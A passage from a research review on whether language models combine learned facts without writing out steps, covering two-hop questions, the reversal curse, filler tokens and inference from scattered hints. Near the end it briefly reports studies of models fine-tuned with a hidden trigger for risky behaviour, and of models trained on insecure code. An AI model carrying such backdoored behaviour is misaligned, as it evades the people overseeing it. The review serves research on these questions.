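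The assumption that storage space is scarce doesn't hold for large models. Llama 3 8B has 8 billion parameters, and two copies of the facts about Balesni and colleagues' 693 couples would fill a tiny fraction of them. The argument does explain why learning a fact once may not be enough, but lack of space can't be why Llama 3 8B didn't make the second copy. More likely, it didn't make one because nothing in the training data required it.

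### When training covers every word

A looped transformer uses the same layers repeatedly, so it should do better if ordinary networks fail because they need two copies of each fact. In several experiments, looped networks did combine facts they had learned only separately. But much of the research on small networks, including Johnston and colleagues', computed the loss only on the answer, whereas language models learn to predict every token.

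Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, tested whether this matters. They trained networks on facts about 1,000 entities but included only half of them in two-hop examples. On two-hop questions about the other half, a standard network and a plain looped one scored no more than 1.2%, whichever loss they used. The data had only twice as many two-hop examples as single facts, and Zhang and Chen say that a looped network can succeed when that ratio is much higher.

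They then designed looped networks that convert the result of the first pass back into a word's vector, so that Hay enters the second pass in the same form as when the word "Hay" is in the input. Two of the three versions answered nearly all the questions when the training loss covered only the answer. When the loss covered every word, one of those two scored almost zero, and the other reached an average peak of 78% and then got worse in most runs.

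The first version failed because ordinary training teaches the network to predict a relation at the point where it needs to identify a person. In the sentence "Russ's spouse's birthplace is Showing", the network has to work out that the spouse is Hay right after "Russ's spouse's", but the next word it is trained to predict there is "birthplace". When Zhang and Chen removed this one target from the loss, accuracy reached between 81% and 98% in all four runs, but later fell to 13% or less.

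The gradual decline is harder to explain. In the more successful version, it began in the second hop, while the network could still recall both facts. Zhang and Chen changed the training targets to remove the effects of the particular sentences in the training set. The average peak rose to 93%, but the decline remained. These results show that a network that can learn to chain facts when it trains only on answers can fail to learn this, or lose the ability, under the loss that language models use. The networks were small and the sentences had a rigid format, so the results don't show that large models lose the ability in this way.

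### Why learning A to B doesn't teach B to A

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, followed the weights of very simple models through training. In the simplest case, the weights form a table with a row for each word the model reads and a column for each word that may come next. The score of word *y* after word *x* is:

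score(*y* | *x*) = *x*ᵀΘ*y*

Here Θ is the table, and if every word has its own separate position in the vectors *x* and *y*, the formula picks out a single cell. Training on the two facts about Russ and Hay affects the cells as follows:

| Word the model reads | Score for "Russ" | Score for "Hay" | Score for "Showing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russ | Doesn't rise | Rises | Doesn't rise |
| Hay | Doesn't rise | Doesn't rise | Rises |

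Training on "Russ is married to Hay" raises the model's score for "Hay" after "Russ". The scores for "Russ" after "Hay" and for "Showing" after "Russ" are in different cells, so the model gets no better at naming Hay's husband or at going straight from Russ to Showing.

Zhu and colleagues proved similar results for a one-layer transformer. As training continues, the probability of each trained fact approaches 1, but the probability of its reverse never exceeds 1/*M*, where *M* is the vocabulary size. This holds even if many other facts appear in the training data in both directions. The same limit applies to the probability of C given A when the model has learned A to B and B to C separately. They also trained a 24-layer network on 140 pairs in both directions and 60 in only one. It learned the training sentences almost perfectly, but its predictions in the missing direction were no better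 than a uniform guess.

*Position* (2025) uses a similar one-layer argument for LoRAs, small sets of added weights that store new knowledge while the original model stays fixed. If one LoRA holds the first fact and another holds the second, adding both to the model doesn't let it chain them.

These proofs assume that each name is a single token, that the weights start at zero and that training on one name doesn't change the rows for other names. In a real model, names consist of several tokens and their representations overlap. Still, the results closely match Berglund and colleagues' experiment, in which examples in both orders didn't help either. The prediction about chaining is too strong for larger networks, since Wang and colleagues' networks and Llama 3 8B both correctly answered some two-hop questions that no training text had answered.

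### How an association spreads to new cases

Zhu and colleagues also simplified their transformer by merging two matrices in each attention layer. In a real transformer, the value matrix extracts information from the words the layer attends to, and the output matrix adds that information to the network's internal state. Theorists often replace the two with their product because this doesn't change what the model can compute, but Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *Generalization or Hallucination?* that it changes what the model learns.

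In Huang and colleagues' task, the training data gives every person's city but only some people's language. If the people in Paris whose language is given all speak French, the model should infer that the others in Paris do too. Huang and colleagues trained both kinds of one-layer model on 80 people in 20 groups of four, with the second fact given for only one person in each group. Both models learned the training data perfectly, but only the one with two separate matrices, not the one with a merged matrix, also got the missing facts right.

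A table with one empty cell gives the idea. Ann and Raul both live in Paris, and the training data says only that Ann speaks French:

| | Ann | Raul |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 1 |
| French | 1 | *x* |

Among all the solutions that fit the data, gradient descent tends towards the one with the smallest weights. For a merged matrix, the measure of size is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all the squared entries. Here it is smallest when *x* = 0, so the model learns nothing about Raul's language. For two separate matrices, the relevant measure is the nuclear norm of their product, which is small when a few shared patterns account for the whole table. In this example, for *x* up to 1:

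nuclear norm = √((*x* − 1)² + 4)

This is about 2.24 at *x* = 0 and falls to its minimum of 2 at *x* = 1. The cheapest solution is therefore to treat Raul exactly like Ann. The theorem itself concerns the margin, the difference between the score of the right answer and that of a wrong one. For people whose second fact is missing, the merged matrix gives a margin of zero between possible answers to that question. The two separate matrices give a margin of at least

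min(√(*m*<sub>train</sub> ÷ *m*<sub>test</sub>), 1)

where *m*<sub>train</sub> is the number of people in a group whose second fact is in the training data and *m*<sub>test</sub> is the number whose second fact is missing. One complete example for every three incomplete ones gives a margin of at least 0.58, so a few examples are enough.

Nothing in this argument depends on whether the inference makes sense. If Ann lives in Paris and writes programs in Java, the same pressure leads the model to conclude that Raul writes programs in Java too. Huang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning five language models on invented people. The table gives the average rank of the "correct" answer among ten candidates, with 0 as the best possible score:

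| Model | City and its real language | City and a wrong language | Country and programming language | Profession and colour | Sport and music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

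Huang and colleagues conclude that the same mechanism produces both correct generalisation and hallucination, but the evidence that it produces hallucination is uneven. Only five of the ten candidates were answers of the right type, so choosing among those five at random would give an average rank of 2. The models did better than that on most of the arbitrary associations, sometimes by a wide margin, but Qwen 2 7B did worse on two and Mistral 7B learned nothing measurable about the wrong languages. What a model has already learned about Paris evidently affects how easily it learns a false rule about Paris, and a one-layer model that starts with no learned facts can't capture this.

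The same kind of table helps explain why some repairs work. Lin and colleagues' identity bridge fills the third of four cells, so the simplest way to complete the table is to link Russ to Showing. Ma and colleagues proved that keeping the matrices separate doesn't cure the reversal curse by itself, because a fact learned in one direction leaves the other three cells empty. Adding identity examples for both people fills two of those cells, leaving only one empty. They showed that the reversal task is then mathematically equivalent to Huang and colleagues' task, if the vectors for the relations have suitable values.

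The guarantee also disappears when *m*<sub>train</sub> is zero, as it was in Balesni and colleagues' experiment. Only Russ was married to Hay, so no other spouse's answer could carry over to him. By contrast, Mehri and Schütze's models saw emblems for many European places before they had to supply one for Munich, and they did much better. The success with Scala is harder to explain this way. No fine-tuning example gave the creator of anyone's favourite language, so any examples to generalise from must have come from pretraining. The proof also covers only a single layer in which the attention paid to each word is fixed, whereas Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and could have looked up Scala's creator as a separate step.

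## Tests of existing models on real-world facts

Huang and colleagues chose which people's second fact to leave out of the training data. Nobody outside the laboratories knows what was left out of the training data for the models most people use, so a model that answers correctly about real facts may have memorised the answer. However, a failure to combine real facts can't be a side effect of fine-tuning.

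### The gap from GPT-3 onwards

In 2022, Press and colleagues measured the compositionality gap in GPT-3 models. Larger models answered more single-fact questions correctly, but their accuracy on two-hop questions improved more slowly. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) cite this result as evidence that the gap does not shrink as models grow.

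*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* repeated the measurement on newer models and found that the gap does shrink, up to a point. Each prompt gave ten solved examples and then only an input, such as a book's title, and the model had to reply with the author's year of birth. The table below gives the gaps, in percent, for four tasks: two require real facts, one asks for the Spanish translation of a word's opposite, and one is simple arithmetic.

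| Comparison | Gap in the first model | Gap in the second model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 with 1 billion and 405 billion parameters | 72 | 39 |
| OLMo 2 with 1 billion and 32 billion parameters | 74 | 49 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 | 41 | 31 |
| GPT-4o and the reasoning model o4-mini | 49 | 18 |

The improvement from increasing model size levelled off, and the instruction-tuned version of the largest Llama did no better than the 70-billion-parameter model. The reasoning models could use up to 2,000 tokens of chain of thought before answering, so their results in the last two rows provide little evidence about implicit inference.

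A smaller gap could also mean that larger models have memorised more of the combined answers. The paper's measurements inside the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 make this plausible. When the model translated a word's opposite into Spanish, the logit lens showed the English opposite first, but when the model correctly gave the birth year of a film's director, the logit lens never showed the director. Across tasks, accuracy was only weakly related to whether the intermediate step was visible (*r*² = 0.22). The step tended to be missing where a single fixed shift could turn the vector for the input into the vector for the final answer.

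More recent models still often fail to combine facts that they get right individually. *Omanic* (2026) sorted multi-hop questions by how many of the individual facts a model got wrong. On questions where they got all the facts right, the models tested still averaged only about 60% accuracy when they had to answer directly.

### Looking for each hop separately

Yang and colleagues tested whether Llama 2 models perform the two hops, regardless of their final answer. They built 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types from Wikidata, a public database of facts. One prompt is "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder.

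To detect the first hop, the researchers applied the logit lens at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and recorded the log probability of the first token of Stevie Wonder's name. They then replaced "Superstition" with "Thriller", or "singer" with another relation, and measured again. They counted a success when the original wording gave the token a higher probability. A model that ignored the description would succeed half the time.

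For the second hop, they needed to know whether the model uses Stevie Wonder once it has identified him. They compared its predictions for the two-hop prompt, *p*₂, with its predictions for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is", *p*₁:

consistency = −½*H*(*p*₂, *p*₁) − ½*H*(*p*₁, *p*₂)

*H* is again the cross-entropy, so the score rises as the two sets of predictions become more alike. The researchers nudged the internal state in the direction that most increases the recall of Stevie Wonder, and counted a success if consistency rose too. Chance is again 50%. The table shows the success rate at the best layer, in percent:

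| Test | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, changing the song | 71 | 72 | 78 |
| First hop, changing the relation | 63 | 64 | 76 |
| Second hop | 64 | 65 | 61 |

The first hop became more reliable with model size but the second did not, which could explain why the gap Press and colleagues found persisted in larger models. In the smallest model, both tests succeeded together on up to 46% of prompts, compared with 25% expected by chance. Results varied widely by type of prompt. In the 70-billion-parameter model, 12 of the 52 types showed strong evidence of both hops. Prompts that identify a country by its president and ask for its anthem showed it at every model size.

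A success on the second hop means only that a tiny intervention moved the predictions in the right direction. The answer may still have been wrong, so these percentages aren't accuracy scores. The method could also miss reasoning spread over several layers, so Yang and colleagues regard their figures as a possible lower bound.

### Removing the shortcuts

In a later study, Yang and colleagues tested accuracy while trying to exclude every question that a model could answer from memory. They again drew pairs of facts from Wikidata, with a country, city, university or year as the bridge entity. They avoided facts that change, such as who is married to whom, and pairs in which the starting entity has another obvious connection to the answer. The second rule excludes the question about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, because she was also born in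 that country.

Some names, such as "University of Washington", reveal the bridge entity. The researchers prompted two other language models to guess the country from the name alone, and dropped the question if either guessed correctly. About 100,000 questions remained.

Yang and colleagues then applied their strictest filter. They searched six public training corpora, with about 4.8 billion different documents, and removed a question if any name for the entity in the question appeared in the same document as any name for the answer. Models usually train on pieces of documents, so checking whole documents excludes more questions than necessary. About 32,000 questions remained. Very many of these were about years, so the researchers removed some of them. The final set has 7,232 questions.

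Other exclusions depended on each model's behavior. A question didn't count if the model still answered correctly when "the person" replaced the name in the prompt. It also didn't count if the model wrote the bridge entity before the answer or listed several candidates.

Yang and colleagues tested 41 models from 2024 or earlier. The table gives latent composability, the complement of the compositionality gap, for the two best:

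| Bridge entity | Questions in the set | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (%) | GPT-4o (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 166 | 82.6 | 84.5 |
| Year | 6,975 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| All four types | 7,232 | 8.4 | 7.6 |

The overall scores are low because 96% of the questions involve a year. Yang and colleagues point out that the same models would have looked very capable on a set made up mostly of country questions. An overall score on either set would not measure a general ability to combine facts.

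In one successful example, the model was asked for the anthem of the country where the Royal University of Law and Economics is based, and it answered "Nokor Reach", the anthem of Cambodia. In a failed example, the model could state that Nyenrode Business University was founded in 1946 and that Hermann Hesse won that year's Nobel Prize in Literature. But when asked who won the prize in the university's founding year, it answered Albert Camus.

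Writing out the steps removed most of the difficulty, raising GPT-4o's score from 7.6% to 92.8%. It worked about equally well for countries and years. Telling Claude 3.5 Sonnet to think step by step "only internally" did not help, and the model scored 6.1% even with a hint to work out the birth year first. Larger models did only slightly better than smaller ones in the same family. On questions where both had learned the facts, GPT-4o scored 6.7 percentage points higher than GPT-4o-mini.

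When Yang and colleagues built a second set with nearly the same mix of question types but without the filters, the average score was about three times as high. They also checked Press and colleagues' questions against one public corpus. Press and colleagues had tried to choose combinations that were unlikely to appear in training text, but had not counted how often they did. The celebrity and the answer appeared together in at least one document for all 468 questions about the capital of a celebrity's country, but for only 21% of questions about the country's name in Urdu.

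### Why countries and not years

The high scores for countries could have come from an incomplete filter, since the public corpora only approximate GPT-4o's training data. Yang and colleagues repeated the check with Google Search, removing every country question whose starting entity and answer appeared together on any page it found. For the five models with enough questions left to score, latent composability fell by an average of only about 3% in relative terms, so direct co-occurrence is unlikely to explain the high scores.

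Yang and colleagues suspect that pretraining text combines facts about countries more often than facts about years. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that small networks could use a fact as a second hop only after being trained on examples that used it that way. Writers often refer to a country by description and then mention its capital or anthem, but they have little reason to mention who won a Nobel Prize in the year somebody was born. Nobody has counted such passages in real training data, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

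The first hop may be weaker for years too. Yang and colleagues took the internal state of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model at the end of a description, such as "the year Scarlett Johansson was born", copied it into another prompt, and checked whether the model then produced the bridge entity. It did so more often for countries than for years, although it knew both facts in every case.

The filters also can't rule out a looser kind of association. Text about a Cambodian university is likely to contain Khmer names and mention Phnom Penh, as is text about Cambodia's anthem. Training could therefore link the university to the anthem through these shared words, even though no document mentions both. Birth years offer few such links, because text about a person born in 1954 doesn't resemble text about that year's prizewinners.

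Such an association would resemble the direct link that Lin and colleagues found signs of in pretrained models. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* reports the same pattern on MuSiQue, a separate set of multi-hop questions. Replacing the model's internal representation of Cambodia with another country's, as Anthropic's researchers did with Texas and California, would help distinguish a direct link from a real second hop. If the model then gave the other country's anthem, it must have been using the bridge entity.

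### Models with public training data

OLMo 7B is an exception to the secrecy because its developers published the training text in the order used in training, along with hundreds of saved copies of the model from different stages. Yang and colleagues could therefore be certain that a question's starting entity and its answer had never appeared in the same training sequence. They found 110 such questions for which the model could state both facts at some stage and a correct answer was unlikely to be a guess. The model answered 13 of them correctly at some point, and in 12 of these, the correct answer came only after it had learned both single facts.

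This is the most direct evidence that ordinary pretraining can teach a model to combine real facts it never saw together, but it is weak. The model had 557 chances to answer each question correctly, one for each saved copy, and needed to succeed only once. The timing of the correct answers is more persuasive than the 12% success rate, because lucky guesses could just as easily have come before the model learned the second fact.

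Searching for names, as Yang and colleagues did, can also miss co-occurrences, because a page may call the Buffalo Bills "the team", or find false ones, because "Buffalo" may mean the city. To avoid such errors, *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) labelled the people, places and things mentioned in the English Wikipedia, including those referred to only by a pronoun or description. It then trained 12 models of up to 1 billion parameters on the labelled text, so that every passage mentioning a given pair of entities could be looked up.

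When they retrieved many passages for an entity, over 97% of the passages were about it. The share fell to 27% with a search that ignored capitalization and accepted every known alias. Most errors in such a search are harmless for Yang and colleagues' purposes, because they only remove questions that could have stayed. Descriptions of an entity that the search misses are a more serious problem, because they let through pairs that do appear together in a document.

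Gottesman and colleagues tested their models on single facts, such as which network broadcasts a certain television programme. Accuracy correlated more strongly with the number of passages that mentioned both the subject and the answer than with the popularity of either one. The largest model answered 7.4% of all questions correctly, but 66% of those whose subject and answer often appeared together. Making the models bigger helped with facts found in at least 100 passages but did little for rarer ones. Accuracy on frequent facts was also higher when the passages gave both names in full.

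Models learn single facts from text in which the subject and answer co-occur, so this result is unsurprising for one-hop questions. It matters for two-hop questions because a model can memorise the answer as a single fact instead of combining two. Gottesman and colleagues did not test two-hop questions, but their labelled corpus would allow a cleaner version of Yang and colleagues' filter.

Frequent co-occurrence may also affect how a model stores a relation. In the open OLMo models, *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) found a correlation of 0.82 between how often a relation's subject and object appear together and how close the model comes to representing the relation as a linear map. How often either appeared on its own was a weaker predictor. Mehri and Schütze found that models generalise better from facts that are linearly readable. Together,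 these results suggest that common facts are easier to generalise from as well as to recall, though the two studies measured linearity differently.

### How memorised answers interfere with corrections

Ju, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models*, took 3,000 chains of two to four real-world facts and searched Wikipedia for paragraphs that mention both the first entity and the last. More than two-thirds of the chains had at least one such paragraph. For example, the answer to a question about the nationality of Twitter's chief executive is "United States of America", which appeared alongside Twitter 35,435 times, so a model hardly needs to know who the chief executive is to answer correctly.

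To see whether models rely on such pairs, Ju and colleagues identified the units in GPT-J that contributed most to each answer. They then measured what share of the units that contributed most to the single-fact answers also contributed to the multi-hop answer. This share should be high if the model chains the facts. With direct answers, it was 3.4% for chains whose first and last entities appeared together at most ten times and 2.9% for chains whose first and last entities appeared together more often. With CoT, the shares were 3.6% and 3.5%.

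The differences are in the direction that shortcuts would produce, and that direction stays the same when the threshold for counting a unit changes. But the differences are small, and all the shares are so low that the measure may capture little of how the model reaches its answers. The measure is weaker evidence than Yang and colleagues' accuracy scores.

Shortcuts also interfere with corrections, as Yang and colleagues warned. After an engineer edits a model to change the host country of the next Olympic Games from Japan to France, the model may still place the Games in Asia. Ju and colleagues edited facts in GPT-J and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with three methods, and attributed roughly 20% of the failures on multi-hop questions to shortcuts. The first and last items in those questions' chains of facts tended to co-occur more often. Switching off the units associated with the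 shortcuts made such failures much less common.

### Later models and meaningless extra text

Yang and colleagues left out three-hop questions because they expected scores close to zero. Newer models do better, at least on some questions. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) cites tests by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which Gemini 3 Pro answered 18% of three-hop questions correctly without writing any steps. Gemini's score rose to 34% when the prompt also contained the numbers from 1 to 300. Greenblatt found that such filler also helps Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, although nobody had trained these models to use it. His questions differ from Yang and colleagues', so comparing the scores doesn't measure how much models improved between 2024 and 2026.

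Counting to 300 helps a model recall facts, even though such filler contains no information about them. Each extra token gives the network another position at which to compute, and later positions can read the results through attention. Filler still can't replace a written reasoning step, because it doesn't feed the name of the bridge entity back into the first layer. The extra positions let the model do more computation in parallel, but the longest chain of operations still has to fit into one pass through the layers.

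Brauer and colleagues studied this in two large models with public weights. They placed dots, numbers or letters between the question and the answer and measured accuracy, in percent, before and after:

| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Add two recalled numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon | 21.1 → 24.1 | 27.3 → 35.6 |
| Give a letter from a recalled name, such as the last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61 → 70 | 69 → 75 |
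| Solve a short system of equations | 31.1 → 61.0 | 18.4 → 36.4 |

As filler, dots worked about as well as numbers in order, while scrambled sequences helped less. Filler placed before the question had no effect, as one would expect, since the model can't start work on a question it hasn't read. The benefit varied among large models. Qwen 3 gained four points on the letter task and nothing on addition.

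When DeepSeek V3 correctly added two recalled numbers, the logit lens showed the first number early in the filler dots, the second later, and the sum just before the answer. When the model got the sum wrong, both numbers were usually still readable but the sum was missing. In these cases the model had recalled the facts but failed to combine them, so the compositionality gap was visible in its internal activations.

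To check that the model uses these states, Brauer and colleagues gave it two questions that add the same number to different facts, then copied the filler states from the first question into the second. The first question's answer rose from about 96th place to about 11th in the model's ranking of answers to the second, and it became the model's actual answer 13% of the time. The filler positions therefore influence the answer, though they are evidently not its only source.

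None of the three tasks is quite like asking where Russ's spouse was born, which requires recalling one fact to find the next. A model can recall the atomic numbers in parallel, as it can the ages in Wang and colleagues' comparisons of two people, and picking out the last letter of a name doesn't require a second fact about the world. DeepSeek V3 gained most on equations, which don't require recalling any facts.

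*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) also studied arithmetic, testing filler on 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Gemini 3 and the Claude Opus models gained the most, and GLM-5 showed no significant gain. GPT-5.5 had little room to improve, since it already solved 98.5% of four-digit multiplications without filler. Recent models can evidently do a good deal of calculation without writing it out, but the prompt contains the numbers to multiply, so these tests don't show whether models can combine facts they must recall from training.

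### The argument from missing discoveries

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has asked a more ambitious version of this report's question, which is why models trained on so much text seem to make so few discoveries by connecting facts in it. The essayist Gwern Branwen discussed the same question in "LLM Daydreaming". If a person had memorised as much of the medical literature as a model has, we might expect them to regularly make discoveries like Swanson's link between fish oil and Raynaud's disease.

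A shortage of such findings would be weak evidence about implicit inference, because discovery requires more than answering a two-hop question. The question names the starting point and both relations, so the model only has to follow them. Swanson had to notice that two groups of articles belonged together when nobody had asked about either in connection with the other. GPT-4o can name the anthem of a university's country, but it might not retrieve the anthem when processing a text about the university. A model might also be able to make a connection but never receive a prompt that calls for it.

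Discoveries by models wouldn't prove that they make implicit inferences either, because a model that reasons in writing for hours could reach an entirely new research result by trying one possible bridge entity after another.

A closer test would train a model only on medical articles published before 1986 and measure whether it gives fish oil a higher probability than other supplements in text about treating Raynaud's disease. Models trained on today's text can't provide that evidence, because the connection appears explicitly in Swanson's papers and in reports of the later trial.

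## Inferring an unstated fact from many indirect hints

Medical articles stated both links in Swanson's fish oil argument outright. Other facts appear in no document but affect what many documents contain. For example, a reader with an atlas could identify an unnamed city from its distances to several other cities. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi et al., 2024) tested whether a language model can do the same when each distance is in a separate training document and the model has to answer without writing out any steps. The paper calls this inductive out-of-context reasoning.

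### Identifying a city from its distances

One distance places the city on a circle. A second distance gives another circle, which usually crosses the first at two points, and a third distance determines which point is correct. Three exact distances would be enough, but each distance item in the training data gave only one, rounded to the nearest hundred kilometres and with a random error of up to 200 kilometres. Other items gave a direction, for example that "City 50337" is north of Kinshasa.

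Treutlein and colleagues replaced the names of Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos with code numbers, such as City 50337 for Paris. They compared each hidden city with 500 named cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that the model could not simply learn which cities were nearby. This gave about 5,000 training items per hidden city, none of which named a hidden city or its country. They fine-tuned ten GPT-3.5 models, each with different code numbers.

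When asked which city a code number stood for, the models gave the right name 56% of the time on average. A model that had learned only the five possible cities would score about 20%. In another test, the models had to pick a common food in City 50337 from five dishes, four of them from countries near France. Treutlein and colleagues call this a two-hop question, because the model has to get from the code number to France, a link that no document had stated, and then from France to French food. The models often completed both hops, giving the right dish an average probability of 57%.

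Two features of the design made the task easier. Treutlein and colleagues explained in every prompt that a GPS company had given code numbers to real cities, which indicated that the answer should be a city. The hidden cities were also all famous. When the researchers hid Ankara instead, the models tended to output Istanbul, even after training on distances to nearby Turkish cities.

### Coins, functions and parities

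Four other tasks used the same approach with different kinds of hidden fact:

| Task | What one training item shows | Hidden fact | Result for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | One flip of a coin called KLS came up heads | KLS comes up heads 70% of the time | Usually knew which way a coin was biased, but not by how much |
| Functions | An unnamed function turns 19 into 6 | The function divides by 3 and rounds down | Wrote a correct definition for most of the simple functions |
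| Mixture of functions | 76, 45 and −19 become 75, 44 and −20 | Every item uses either *x* − 1 or 3*x* | Poor, but better than the baseline |
| Parity | The sum of several variables is odd | Which variables are 1 and which are 0 | Gave the right values an average probability of 80% |

Most of these tests compared the probability that a model assigned to the right answer with a baseline, which was the probability it assigned to that same answer when asked about a different coin, function or variable. This controls for any tendency to favour an answer regardless of the question.

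The coin task shows most clearly that a model can pool a large number of hints. Each training item reported a single flip, and the bias of a coin was either 0.7 or 0.8. The number of flips needed to tell these apart with 90% confidence is roughly

*n* ≈ (1.28 × (√(0.7 × 0.3) + √(0.8 × 0.2)) ÷ 0.1)² ≈ 121

where the square roots measure how much single flips vary, 0.1 is the difference between the biases, and 1.28 comes from the 90% confidence level. Treutlein and colleagues' exact calculation gives 122. When asked to choose, every model preferred 0.8, including those trained on coins with a bias of 0.7. But the models trained on 0.8 preferred it more strongly, enough for the researchers to tell which bias 22 of the 24 GPT-3.5 models had trained on. The information was in the weights even when the model's answer was wrong. One reason may be that the models learned exaggerated biases, and gave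 a coin that came up heads 80% of the time a probability above 90%.

Some training items in the parity task reveal a variable's value on their own. Treutlein and colleagues built each sum by drawing four to six variables from a set of eight, and could draw the same one twice. A variable that appears twice doesn't affect whether the sum is odd, so a sum such as A + A + B + B + C reveals the value of C. By a simple count, about 6% of the training items determine a single variable in this way. To infer a value from the others, the model has to combine several sums.

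GPT-3.5's success on the functions task was uneven, for reasons that remain unclear. It defined *x* − 1 correctly about 65% of the time, but showed no sign that it could define *x* + 5. It often answered *x* + 1, *x* + 2 or *x* + 3 instead, so it seems to have learned that the function adds a small number, but not which one. In a separate experiment, it did well on functions with large constants, such as *x* + 883, which were probably rare in its pretraining data. It could also work backwards from an output to an input, despite the reversal curse. Treutlein and colleagues suggest this was because it could already invert simple arithmetic.

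These model versions date from 2023 and early 2024. GPT-4 did better overall than GPT-3.5 on the four tasks both were tested on, and unlike GPT-3.5, it could distinguish biased coins from fair ones. Treutlein and colleagues also repeated the parity task with Llama 3, and both the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions beat the baseline.

### The same hints in the prompt

Models answer two-hop questions most easily when the facts are in the prompt, but Treutlein and colleagues found that fine-tuning on hints worked better than putting them in the prompt. They gave GPT-3.5, without fine-tuning, up to 200 relevant training items in its prompt and asked it the same questions as the fine-tuned models. It essentially failed on the city, coin and parity tasks. On the two function tasks, it beat the baseline but did worse overall than the fine-tuned models.

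The comparison gives fine-tuning an advantage, since it used up to 32,000 items. Treutlein and colleagues also did not try to improve the prompts or let the model reason in writing about the items. However, going from 10 to 200 items in the prompt made little or no difference, so more items might not have helped much. With the distances in the prompt, GPT-4o did better than GPT-3.5 but still worse than fine-tuned models.

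Treutlein and colleagues also conclude from this result that the models probably inferred the hidden facts during training. A fine-tuned model could in principle memorise thousands of distances and work out the city only when asked. But if GPT-3.5 can't identify the city from 200 distances it can read directly, it is unlikely to do so from distances it first has to recall.

### Models that describe their own training

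Examples of a model's own behaviour can serve as hints too. Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to always choose the risky option, or always the safe one, in many invented situations. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) report in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* that these models could describe their own preference, for example by stating "I am risky", although the training data never labelled any option as risky. According to *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), a model that Betley and colleagues trained on examples of insecure code described its own code as insecure.

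The same paper describes later work by Betley and colleagues, in which a model trained to give bird names from the 19th century began to behave more generally as if it were living in that century. No single bird name implies this, but a model that has adopted the whole period will predict all the names well.

Each of these hidden facts is a trait that many examples share. The model can describe the trait without recalling any particular choice or line of code, just as it can name Paris without recalling any particular distance.

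### Why pooling can succeed where chaining fails

Suppose that fine-tuning could change only one thing, a vector *v* that the network adds to its internal state whenever it reads "City 50337". The total loss is a sum over the training items:

*L*(*v*) = *L*₁(*v*) + *L*₂(*v*) + … + *L*ₙ(*v*)

Many vectors for "City 50337" would give the right distance to Sydney. But a vector that makes the network process "City 50337" as it processes "Paris" reduces the loss on nearly every item, so the adjustments from thousands of items add up. The network can then use everything it has already learned about Paris, including facts about its food.

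The adjustments don't add up this way for Russ and Hay, because neither document's loss depends on whether the model can connect the two facts. Repeating the documents only strengthens the model's knowledge of each fact separately.

Wang, Engels and colleagues tested the first half of this explanation on Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from 2025. They fine-tuned it on several of these tasks with a LoRA in a single layer, then measured what the added weights contributed at 20 positions in a training example and 20 in an unrelated passage. Nearly all the contributions lay along a single line, so the LoRA was in effect adding one fixed vector, known as a steering vector.

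They then trained such a vector directly, without a LoRA, and it worked at least as well as ordinary fine-tuning on the city, function and risk tasks. For the risk task, the LoRA's vector was also interpretable in many layers. When they applied the logit lens to the vector for safe choices, the top words included "cautious" and words for "reduce" in several languages. This would explain why a model trained to make safe choices can describe itself as cautious, since the same vector affects both its choices and its words.

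The results also show that the explanation is too simple in places. A LoRA spread over all the layers almost completely failed to carry over to the test questions about cities and functions, so success depended on the training method. For Tokyo, success was limited to a few middle layers. Wang, Engels and colleagues also calculated the most obvious candidate for the vector, the difference between the network's state for a real name and its state for the code. This difference worked in early layers too, but the trained vectors bore little resemblance to it. They also differed greatly from one another when training started from different random values. Many vectors can apparently have the same effect, so training doesn't have to find a single "Paris direction".

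The explanation remains untested in one case. Betley and colleagues trained models to make risky choices only when a trigger was present, and found that the models could report having such a trigger. Gemma learned the behaviour but could not report it, whether it was trained with a LoRA or a steering vector, so we can't tell from this result whether a single vector could be enough for a hidden fact of this kind.

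The small networks trained from scratch support the second half of the explanation, that chaining fails because it needs two stored facts in sequence, but Wang, Engels and colleagues did not test it. Treutlein and colleagues' functions task also provides a hint of this. After practice with eight other functions, GPT-3.5 had to combine functions it had learned only from inputs and outputs. It exceeded the baseline by 20% when adding or subtracting two outputs, which it can compute in parallel, but by only 6% when feeding one function's output into another.

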